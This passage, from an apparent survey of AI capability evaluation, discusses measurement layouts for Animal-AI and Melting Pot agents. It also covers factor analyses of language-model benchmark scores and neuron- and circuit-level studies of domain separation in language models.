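The last three rows don't distinguish the two agents, however many times each attempts the tasks. When both demands always rise together, the results may show that one ability is weaker than the other, but not which one. The demands could easily rise together in practice if the rewards hidden longest are also the hardest to reach.

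Keeping the navigation demand at 0 in every task causes a different problem once the layout includes noise. A navigation ability of 1 then multiplies every success rate by 0.73. An agent that navigates perfectly but fails 27% of tasks at random would produce the same results. To separate navigation from random failure, the analyst needs some tasks with easier or harder routes.

Even with well-chosen tasks, a few results are only weak evidence of an agent's abilities. Suppose the two agents in the table are equally likely beforehand, and we see one success on the first task and one failure on the second. The agent with weak memory is then only about 2.6 times as likely as the other.

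### Contestants in the Animal-AI Olympics

The researchers first applied the larger layout to 68 entries in the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition whose entrants could build their agents by any method. They used 69 tasks that an agent could solve with simple goal-directed behaviour.

Agents with similar success rates got different profiles. Two entries, Juohmaru and daydayup, passed 54% and 52% of the tasks respectively. Juohmaru's estimates were 2.50 for navigation and 0.92 for vision, while daydayup's were 3.48 and 0.74. Daydayup also had more noise (0.48, compared with 0.26 for Juohmaru). Juohmaru failed mostly on small and distant rewards, as expected from the layout.

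With only 69 results per agent, some of these contrasts are weak. The researchers compare two entries, Thursday and MadStorks, which had pass rates of 30% and 28%. They suggest that Thursday navigates better but loses the advantage through a stronger bias to the right. The navigation estimate is 0.71 for Thursday (standard deviation 0.50) and 0.39 for MadStorks (0.33). The bias estimates are 1.14 and 0.19, with standard deviations of about 0.8. With this much uncertainty, the two agents could easily have the same profile.

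The researchers fitted the layout to 80% of the tasks and used it to predict results on the rest, repeating this 15 times. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so lower is better. For agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout scored better than predicting the agent's average success rate for every task.

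The model was less useful for the strongest agents, perhaps partly because of its formulas. Visual ability only goes up to 1.9, and σ(1.9) is 0.87, so taken literally, the formulas give even an agent with the highest possible abilities a success rate of about 0.87 on the easiest task. Yet five entries passed 99% of all the tasks.

Nobody knows the contestants' true abilities, so these results show at most that the profiles are useful for prediction.

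### Thirty agents with known profiles

For the check against known abilities, the researchers turned to object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. They took their tasks from O-PIAAGETS, a large battery that Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*, introduced. Three types of task require object permanence:

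- In the cup tasks, a reward drops behind one of several barriers, and the agent has to choose the right ramp. It can't go back if it chooses wrongly.
- In the grid tasks, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes.
- In the chick tasks, based on an experiment with day-old chicks, the reward starts rolling and the lights go out. In the dark it rolls behind a wall on one side, and the agent has to work out where it went.

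The researchers used 359 cup tasks, 191 grid tasks and 36 chick tasks of this kind. They added control tasks, in which the reward stays visible, and basic tests of navigation, bringing the total to 2,188 tasks.

They then split into two teams. Team A invented the agents and generated their results, and Team B built the layout and estimated the profiles without knowing how Team A had designed the agents. Each agent was a rule giving the probability of passing a task with certain features. Team A used the rule to generate a list of passes and failures, so the agents never moved around the arena. The researchers used rules because training a varied set of real agents to have specified abilities would have been extremely difficult.

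Some agents were simple reference cases, such as one that passed every task and one that passed half of the tasks at random. Others had object permanence and one weakness. Agent 6, for example, passed 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of tasks with it. A third group could solve only certain types of object-permanence task. Two "fraudsters" lacked object permanence but went where they had last seen the reward.

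Team B's layout had seven capabilities: object permanence, memory, vision, navigation on flat ground, and the ability to deal with ramps, platforms and lava. When a task hides the reward, the layout calculates

memory performance = σ(memory − seconds hidden)

object-permanence performance = memory performance × σ(object permanence − seconds hidden × number of hiding places)

When nothing hides the reward, the second value is 1. The layout multiplies this value by the navigation and visual performances and adds noise as before.

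Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It identified all the reference agents and most of those with a single weakness, including agent 6, whose estimated ability with lava was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also put all seven abilities on that scale and calculated the root-mean-square error of the estimates.

| Ability | Error for all 30 agents | Error for 13 agents designed only with features in the layout |
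|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If true abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 every time would give an error of 0.29. The designed abilities weren't spread like that, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests 0.28 for object permanence is a poor result. The error fell to 0.13 for the agents whose rules used only features in the layout. Even for those agents, the estimates for vision and ramps were still fairly inaccurate.

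Many of the mistakes occurred because the layout was missing something. Agent 8 usually failed when the barrier was bright green, but Team B's layout had no feature for colour, so the team identified a slight weakness with lava instead. Agent 17 had object permanence but a poor memory, and its estimate for object permanence was 28, compared with about 50 for an agent that passed everything. In this layout, object-permanence performance depends on memory, and the estimates did not separate the two abilities.

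Accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate profile. Agent 23 passed the cup tasks and the basic tasks and failed the rest. Team B concluded that it struggled with platforms and had little object permanence. The mistake was reasonable because the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. The layout still predicted the agent's results on new tasks almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012, compared with 0.250 for predictions based on the agent's average success rate. As long as platforms and task type vary together, an explanation based on either predicts equally well. Across all 30 agents, the layout predicted better than the average success rate for 21, equally well for 4 and worse for 5.

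Team B wrongly credited both fraudsters with object permanence. Going to where the reward was last visible works on every task except some of the chick tasks. There were only 36 chick tasks, so one fraudster passed 99% of all tasks. More cup tasks would not have helped Team B distinguish fraudsters from agents with object permanence, because both pass them equally often.

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* proposes a framework that suits this problem better, although it is meant for language models. It assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the strategy a system uses, and accounts for task demands and other influences on performance. Suppose an agent that tracks hidden objects passes 95% of chick tasks. The second fraudster passes 25% of those on which its strategy doesn't work. One failure on such a task is then 15 times as likely for the fraudster as for the tracking agent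 (0.75 against 0.05), while a result on a cup task favours neither hypothesis. Team B's layout doesn't include the fraudster's strategy. Even with many more chick tasks in the battery, the failures would have lowered the estimate of one of the seven abilities, and the analyst would still have had to guess why.

### Cooperation in Melting Pot

Tešić and colleagues applied measurement layouts to a competition where the entries' true profiles were again unknown, although the organisers reported how the winning entry worked. The competition used Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds that test how well agents cooperate. Each entry controlled some of the agents in a world and had to cooperate with others supplied by the organisers. There were 51 test scenarios, and most entries played each one 80 times.

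The organisers had marked each scenario for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as reciprocity and forgiveness. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism occurred in exactly the same scenarios, and teaching and sanctioning also always occurred together, so Tešić and colleagues kept one demand from each group. The ability they call "time pressure" could therefore just as well be "partner choice". They also dropped every demand that wasn't associated with lower scores, which left seven: time pressure, teaching, reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions, being a visitor and behaving well towards newcomers. Because they chose demands by their relation to the scores, the data could not contradict the assumption that demands make scenarios harder.

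They fitted a separate layout to each entry. For each of the seven demands, the layout uses a factor θ, the entry's ability, if the demand is present, and a factor ρ, which they call the base chance, if it is absent:

expected score = λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λ₇, where λⱼ = θⱼ if demand j is present and ρ if it is absent

The priors make every ability from 0 to 1 equally likely and put more weight on high base chances. Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance, ρ, as the probability of success when a scenario makes no demands, but under the formula the expected score in such a scenario is ρ⁷. One entry from Team 2 has a base chance of 0.85 and an expected score of 0.33, while one from Team 5 has a base chance of 0.80 and an expected score of 0.22, so small differences in the base chance produce large differences in expected score.

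The Team 2 entry is much worse than the Team 5 entry at following conventions, with an ability of 0.35 against 0.68. In a scenario where this is the only demand, its expected score drops to 0.14, below the Team 5 entry's 0.18. Tešić and colleagues found more widely that some low-scoring entries had higher estimates for following conventions and for reciprocity than some high-scoring ones, while the high-scoring ones had higher base chances. They suggest that the leading entries did well mainly in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. The entries hardly differed on teaching, forgiveness and time pressure, possibly because few scenarios involved them.

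The organisers reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular worlds. Its high base chance is consistent with that report, and this comparison is the closest these studies come to checking a profile against how an agent works. But several entries that had learned their behaviour had similarly high base chances, so the profile alone would not have been enough to identify the hard-coding.

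The layouts predicted held-out scores about as well as linear regression and slightly worse than two more flexible machine-learning methods. For several entries, none of these methods predicted scores well. Tešić and colleagues compared profiles only for entries where the layout explained more than 25% of the variance in scores.

### From designed agents to trained networks

The 13 agents with the most accurate estimates had rules that used the same features as Team B's layout. Their results show that the sampling works and that the tasks contain enough information, provided the layout has roughly the right structure. But a trained network may respond to features that no analyst has thought of, as agent 8 did to green barriers. It may also combine its abilities without multiplying them, for instance by using good eyesight to choose easier routes.

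In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave ten trained networks tasks from the same battery. They compared these agents with 30 children aged four to seven and with a simple program that has no memory and heads for any reward it can see. Five of the agents used PPO, a method that learns directly which actions lead to rewards, and five used Dreamer-v3, which also learns to predict what will happen next. The children passed 74% of their tasks, the simple program 43% and the best trained agent 20%.

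That agent, Dreamer 3, passed 70% of the grid tasks in which the reward stayed visible but only 6% of those in which it was hidden. The gap may reflect a lack of object permanence, but it may also partly reflect how familiar the tasks were, since the agent's training had included all the control tasks and none of the tasks with hidden rewards. A layout with no feature for familiarity would attribute the whole gap to a lack of memory or object permanence. The agent also passed only 18% of the basic tasks, while another Dreamer agent trained only on those tasks passed 80%. Success on hidden rewards is just as hard to interpret, since the program without a memory passed nearly half of the chick tasks meant to require object permanence.

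Voudouris and colleagues did not fit a measurement layout to these agents or examine their activations. No published study seems to have both estimated a trained agent's profile with a layout and examined the agent's internals. The 30 synthetic agents can't be used for this, because each is only a list of passes and failures, with no internals to examine.

The Dreamer agents would be a good place to start because they learn a compressed internal description of the arena. Researchers could train a probe on tasks with visible rewards to read the reward's position from that description, then apply it to chick tasks after the lights come back on. The probe should locate the reward behind the correct wall in an agent that tracks hidden objects, and where the reward was when the lights went out in an agent that uses the fraudsters' strategy. If researchers then replaced that part of the description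 with the same part from a run in which the reward rolled the other way, the agent that tracks hidden objects should go to the wrong wall.

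## One general factor across models, separate neurons within each model

Researchers have studied the internals of language models much more closely than those of Animal-AI agents, and have also run factor analyses on the scores of thousands of language models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all the others, which suggests a single general ability. At first sight, this conflicts with evidence from inside large models, where grammar, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning seem to depend mostly on different neurons.

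### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) report what they believe was the first study of this kind. They analysed the scores of 29 models, with 0.41 to 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. Scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Three factors explained 82% of the variance, which the team named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next token of ordinary text) and reasoning. All three rose with the logarithm of model size, with correlations of 0.70, 0.49 and 0.51 respectively.

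With only 29 models, the three-factor solution fitted badly. A common index of fit was 0.70, when it should be at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way, but it used the same models.

The reasoning factor depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. They had reasoning scores of 3.11 and 3.58, while no other model scored above 1.04, and they account for 78% of the variance in those scores. Both had gone through instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), which correlated at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language modelling factor. The two factors may therefore be separate because of how developers trained the models, whether or not the models use separate components for the two abilities.

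Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. According to the summary in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they had expected separate factors like those in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but no statistical model of that kind fitted acceptably. Instead they found a general factor that explained 66% of the variance and one smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Model size explained about 25% of the variance in the general factor.

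Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that Ilić and Gignac prefer to call the general factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence". They found that it resembles acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

In the most recent of these analyses, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found only one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which compares the data with random data of the same size. The factor explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

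A different choice of tests might have given a less dominant factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, where the task is to find the missing piece of a pattern. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But with only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

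The 156-model analysis doesn't control for size or release date. If newer models are better at everything, any sample that spans several years will contain a general factor for that reason alone. Krakauer separated models by period and calculated the first principal component of their scores on four benchmarks, which is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variance. It accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones.

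The 92% figure suggests that release date is not the whole explanation, since those models came out within about a year of each other. The apparent decline is much less certain. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the four benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm a change.

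### Treating the dominant factor as model size

The summary above comes from Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which argues that the dominant factor is best explained as a proxy for model size. Kearns used results from 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose puzzles range from detecting sarcasm to tracking objects as people swap them. In an ordinary five-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the five factors explained. The logarithm of the number of parameters predicted 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

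Ordinary factor analysis has no place for size. Kearns's structured capabilities model adds it as an influence on every capability:

score = loadings × capabilities + error

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

The first equation is an ordinary factor model. In the second, each capability has its own weight w, so one capability can grow faster with model size than another. The remainder term lets two models of the same size differ in ability.

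Scores don't rise in a straight line with size. They stay near the guessing rate in small models, climb, and level off near 100%. Kearns therefore transforms each score B before fitting the model:

B′ = β + (1/α) × log((B − c) / (1 − B))

Here c is the score a model would get by guessing, and α and β are the subtask's discrimination and difficulty, as in IRT. For a subtask with five answer options, c is 0.2. If α is 1 and β is 0, scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0, 1.10 and 1.95. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the transformed score almost as much as going from 0.6 to 0.8.

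Kearns fitted versions with and without the transformation, and with and without size. The table gives three of them. RMSEA measures misfit, so lower is better.

| Scores | Size included? | Share of the two largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% and 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41% and 37% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% and 36% | 0.068 |

Kearns concludes that including size shows that the dominant factor is illusory. The table suggests a different explanation, because the factor had already split in two when the scores were transformed, before size was added. Adding size then barely changed the shares. The split also doesn't rule out a general factor, since the factors in these models can correlate, and a general ability could explain the correlation.

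Kearns's other argument is that size improves the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. With transformed scores, it fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This is good evidence that size helps to predict capabilities, but it doesn't show that the general factor is just size.

A prediction test gives some evidence that it is more. Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask to estimate how it depends on those capabilities, and predicted the top 20%. The comparison included two other methods. One used only model size, and the other, observational scaling laws, used principal components, which don't account for error specific to one subtask.

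The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and 70% of it comes from a single subtask. But size alone did worse than both on all 19 subtasks. Scores on different subtasks evidently share something that the number of parameters doesn't capture.

Kearns is careful to say that the model is purely observational and can't establish causes, and suggests interventions on circuits as a next step.

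### Separate neurons in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made interventions of this kind in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, although their question came from neuroscience. In people, partly separate brain networks support language, formal reasoning, thinking about other minds and thinking about physical objects. The team asked whether language models develop a similar division without being designed to.

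The researchers assembled 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. They assigned each task to the domain of the brain network that should support it, though many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. The six instruction-tuned models came from four families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters.

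Each task consists of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The team kept only pairs in which a model solved both problems. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the right answer at the last position of the prompt. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model) and calculated the overlap between tasks.

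Two tasks in the same domain shared about 23% of their selected neurons on average (an overlap of 12.9%), while two tasks in different domains shared about 6% (an overlap of 3.0%). In all six models, overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them. Even the 3.0% overlap across domains is well above chance, since random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.1%.

To test whether the neurons affect performance, Han and colleagues took the neurons selected for one task and changed their activations while the model worked on another. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the other problem of the pair. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

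| Domain of the selected neurons | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within the domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning supplies about two thirds of the within-domain pairs, so it dominates the averages. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. For social reasoning, the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points is not quite significant (p = 0.07).

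The size of the losses also depends on the type of ablation. The team also tried mean ablation on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, because this method doesn't push the model towards the wrong answer. The loss fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points within formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Losses were still larger within domains than across them, but a loss of only 1.8 points suggests that the model can mostly work without the information these neurons carry.

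The domains also look less separate when the team counts more neurons. With the top 5% of neurons for each task, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The team attributes this to less specialised neurons further down the ranking, and points out that larger sets overlap more anyway. Those extra neurons may still matter for performance. In Qwen2.5-32B, interfering with the top 5% lowered accuracy in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the top 0.1%. Some of that loss may come from disturbing so many neurons at once. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons could test this.

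### Similar tasks, similar words

The 14.2% overlap within formal reasoning may not be evidence of a shared ability to reason formally, because many of the 20 tasks are nearly identical. Four ask for addition and subtraction, with two or three numbers, in digits or in words, and another four do the same for multiplication and division. We would expect such tasks to share neurons even if arithmetic had nothing to do with logic or code.

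The 20 tasks form 190 pairs, of which 63 match tasks of the same type (arithmetic, logic or code) and 127 mix types. If the mixed pairs overlapped by only 3.1%, the same as pairs from different domains, the same-type pairs would need to overlap by about 37% on average to bring the overall average to 14.2%. That isn't implausibly high for tasks as similar as adding two numbers and adding three, so the overall average alone can't establish a shared ability for formal reasoning.

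Han and colleagues state that tasks of different types in one domain, such as mathematics and code, share substantially more neurons than tasks from different domains. They don't give separate figures for same-domain and cross-domain pairs, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

Their clustering test provides some support. They grouped the 46 tasks by neuron overlap alone and compared the groups with the four domains. The groups scored 0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so most tasks were grouped with others from their own domain. However, they set the number of groups to four in advance, so the test can't show that the tasks naturally form four groups.

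Tasks in one domain also tend to use similar words. Social problems mention people and feelings, and physical problems mention objects and materials. To check whether this could explain the groups, the team repeated the clustering with four measures of prompt similarity. The best measure, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and a simple vocabulary comparison scored 0.12.

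A regression predicted neuron overlap from prompt similarity and from whether two tasks belong to the same domain. After accounting for prompt similarity, the effect of sharing a domain was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations with three of the similarity measures, but only 0.14 with the one based on sentence meaning. A better measure of meaning might reduce the effect further.

These controls cover the prompts but not the answers. The answers are numbers in the arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks, and names of emotions in the three emotion tasks. The team scored neurons at the last position before the answer, so some shared neurons may simply help to produce a number or the name of an emotion.

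The team's other control was GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. It got both problems of a pair right 77% of the time in language tasks but only 3–9% of the time in the other three domains, where guessing would give 25%. It usually gave the same answer to both problems. Overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high, on the edge of significance, when the team left out the language tasks. The team concludes that the separation among the reasoning domains appears only in models that can do the tasks.

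The GPT-2 result makes it unlikely that the datasets produce the pattern automatically, but it is weaker evidence that the groups reflect reasoning. A model that barely distinguishes two problems will give noisy attributions, and noise would hide any grouping, including one based on topic. A more informative control would use a large model and pairs of problems that differ in topic words but require no inference.

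### Shared machinery that the method would miss

If the six large models contained a general reasoning mechanism, this experiment might not find it. Attribution patching multiplies by the change in activation between two problems, so a neuron that is equally active on both scores zero, even if the model's answer depends on it. For "132 − 129" and "130 − 129", the method finds neurons that carry the particular numbers or the answer, but would miss neurons that track the steps of the calculation in the same way for both.

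In three of the four logic tasks, the two problems have identical premises and differ only in whether the task is to pick the right statement or the wrong one. The selected neurons may therefore be involved in reading the question as much as in drawing the inference.

The team also examined only the last position, so they would miss shared processing of earlier words, and they examined neurons but not attention heads. A mechanism that finds the relevant facts in a problem and carries them forward could consist largely of attention heads. The ablations don't address either omission, because they test only the neurons that attribution had already selected.

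The study is therefore good evidence that the neurons most responsible for choosing between two answers differ between domains, but weaker evidence that the domains share no important mechanisms.

### Why the two results can both hold

Even if the separation inside models were complete, the scores could still contain a strong general factor. Factor analysis describes differences between models (between-model structure), whereas ablation examines how one model works (within-model structure). Suppose that scores on four tests each depend on scale and on independent error:

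score = 0.9 × scale + error

Scale here means everything that makes one model larger or better trained than another. If scale and the scores all have variance 1, the error has variance 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Any two tests then correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The first principal component has variance 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, which is 86% of the total variance of 4.

The four tests in this example need not share any neurons. Each could depend on its own, as long as all of them work better in models with more parameters and more training. The resulting 86% is higher than the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

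Controlling for parameter count only partly tests this explanation, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data. When Kearns subtracted what parameter count predicts, the average correlation between subtasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Suppose parameter count correlates at 0.7 with scale in the example above. Controlling for it would then lower the correlation between tests only from 0.81 to 0.68, even though scale accounts for the entire correlation. The remaining 0.48 in Kearns's data could therefore come from a general ability or from parts of scale that parameter count misses.

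The reverse can also happen. Suppose the same 1,000 neurons add 60 points to every model's score on both an arithmetic test and a logic test. The rest of each test's score depends on a separate skill, and the two skills vary independently across models. Scores on the two tests are then uncorrelated, so factor analysis finds no common factor. Yet ablating those neurons would lower any model's score by 60 points on both tests.

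The same gap exists in research on people, where Borsboom and colleagues separate differences between test takers from causes inside any one of them. For intelligence, Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical fact that test scores correlate, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that makes them correlate. Charles Spearman, who discovered the general factor in 1904, thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Three later theories accept the correlations without assuming any such capacity:

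- Sampling theory, which Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916, holds that each test draws on many small elements, and that tests correlate because they have some elements in common.
- Process overlap theory also explains the correlations by shared parts, but the parts are a limited number of mental processes, some of which many different tests need.
- Mutualism holds that separate abilities help one another to develop, so that they end up correlated.

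The neuron data are hard to reconcile with a simple version of sampling theory. If the elements vary independently between models and each matters equally, the correlation between two tests equals the share of elements they have in common. Tasks from different domains share about 6% of their selected neurons, which would give a correlation of about 0.06. Ilić and Gignac observed an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which would require tests to share 73% of their neurons. The calculation is rough, because neurons in different models don't correspond one to one and the 6% covers only the most important ones. Still, with so little overlap, a strong general factor could arise only if different neurons improve together from model to model. Scale would explain that joint improvement without any overlap.

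Abilities may correlate across models because they help one another develop (mutualism), or only because developers scale everything up together. Both explanations are compatible with separate neurons, but training a model further on arithmetic alone could help distinguish them. The model's physical reasoning should also improve if mutualism is right, but stay about the same if scale is the only cause.

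The neuron data fit worst with the idea that a single mechanism produces most of a model's performance in every domain, although the experiment could have missed such a mechanism. Han and colleagues also used short problems that a model answers immediately, whereas several of the ten benchmarks in the 156-model analysis call for long solutions or many actions in a row. A mechanism for keeping track of a long series of steps could therefore raise scores on most of those benchmarks without playing a part in any of the 46 tasks.

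## Grammar and reasoning as separate abilities

When Han and colleagues interfered with language neurons, performance on reasoning tasks hardly changed, which suggests a division between language and reasoning inside the models. Two years earlier, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) had proposed a similar division in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, based on test scores and neuroscience. Formal competence, in their terms, is the ability to get word formation, word meanings and sentence structure right. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of the situation a text describes, and understanding other people.

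The distinction between grammar and reasoning comes from research on people. A set of brain areas called the language network is active when people read or listen to sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still do sums and play chess. Roughly the opposite happens in semantic dementia, where patients can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are orange. Since damage can remove either ability and spare the other, the two must depend on at least partly different parts of the brain.

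In language models, the evidence that grammar and reasoning are separate was uneven performance. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. A model trained on about as much language as a child hears scored 86% on it, close to the 89% that people score. On reasoning, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers well but three-digit numbers badly, and models of the period made mistakes such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might need separate mechanisms for the two abilities, either built in by developers or formed during training. Newer training methods have greatly improved models' reasoning, so the gap in scores is now much less striking.

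A wide gap in scores can't establish two separate abilities, because a single ability produces the same gap if one set of questions is harder. Under the 2PL with a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 passes 88% of items at difficulty −1 and 12% of items at difficulty 3. If the easy items test grammar and the hard ones test arithmetic, the model appears good at grammar and bad at arithmetic. Models with opposite profiles, like the two groups of patients, would be better evidence. Burnell and colleagues found a hint of this, as instruction tuning was associated with higher reasoning scores and lower language modelling scores. But predicting ordinary text takes more than grammar, so the lower language modelling scores may not reflect weaker grammar.

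If models are organised like the brain, grammatical tasks should share components, because the brain's language network responds to both syntax and word meaning. Those components should contribute little to reasoning or recall. Functional tasks don't have to share components with one another, since in people they depend on several different networks.

### Circuits for ten tasks

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looks for separate mechanisms for formal and functional competence in five models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. The models have 2 to 8 billion parameters and had no instruction tuning. The study uses five tasks for each competence.

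| Task | Competence | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Formal | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Gendered pronouns | Formal | Maria said that | she |
| Negative polarity | Formal | The customer that the managers liked has | never (not "ever") |
| Categories of things | Formal | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Plurals of invented words | Formal | There was one trult. Now there are two | trults |
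| Indirect objects | Functional | Alice and Bob went out. Alice gave a bottle to | Bob |
| Entity tracking | Functional | The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the | apple |
| Coloured objects | Functional | I see an orange textbook and a purple cup. What color is the textbook? | orange |
| Greater-than | Functional | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 to 99 |
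| Capitals | Functional | France, whose capital, | Paris |

For each task and model, the team used 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. They scored every connection between components with EAP-IG and kept, as the circuit, the smallest set of top-scoring connections that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. Connections outside the circuit carry activations from the corrupted prompt, so a faithfulness of 0 means that the model behaves as if it had been given that prompt. For example, if a model's preference for plural verbs is 0.6 after "The keys on the cabinet" and −0.6 after "The key on the cabinet", a circuit with a preference of 0.42 has a faithfulness of 1.02/1.2, or 0.85, and a circuit with no preference has a faithfulness of 0.5.

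The circuits overlapped little. Median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. If the circuits are equal in size, an overlap of 0.15 means that two circuits share about 26% of their connections, and 0.11 means that they share about 20%. Nearly all the overlaps were higher than expected by chance, but formal tasks shared so little with one another that it is hard to argue they use a common mechanism for grammar.

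The tasks that overlapped most had similar content. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped at 0.43, and the three tasks that require keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27. Hanna and colleagues also grouped the tasks by overlap. Agreement, negative polarity and invented plurals formed a cluster, but the next task to join them was greater-than, a functional task.

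Differences in circuit size limit how high the overlap can be. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement contains 0.71% of a model's connections and the one for coloured objects contains 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.24. The team therefore also calculated how much of each circuit lies inside each of the others. Large circuits contained much of the small ones, whichever competence they belonged to. The circuit for categories of things, a formal task, contained a larger share of many functional circuits than they contained of it.

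All the functional tasks use English sentences, so some of the overlap might come from processing those sentences. To check, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without sentences: symbolic sums, which they tested only in Llama, and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones.

Much of the overlap between circuits consists of connections between MLPs throughout the network. Every MLP belongs to every circuit. When the team removed this "MLP backbone", the circuits shrank by at least half, but median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. These figures are consistent only if the team removed more than the connections common to all circuits. If those common connections had made up at least half of every circuit, any two circuits would have overlapped by at least 0.33 before the removal.

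### Few shared parts, but some shared function

Cross-task faithfulness separated the two competences better. The median was 0.11 when a circuit for one formal task was tested on another formal task, and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between formal and functional tasks, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping tasks by these scores put all five formal tasks in one cluster. The separation was even clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections.

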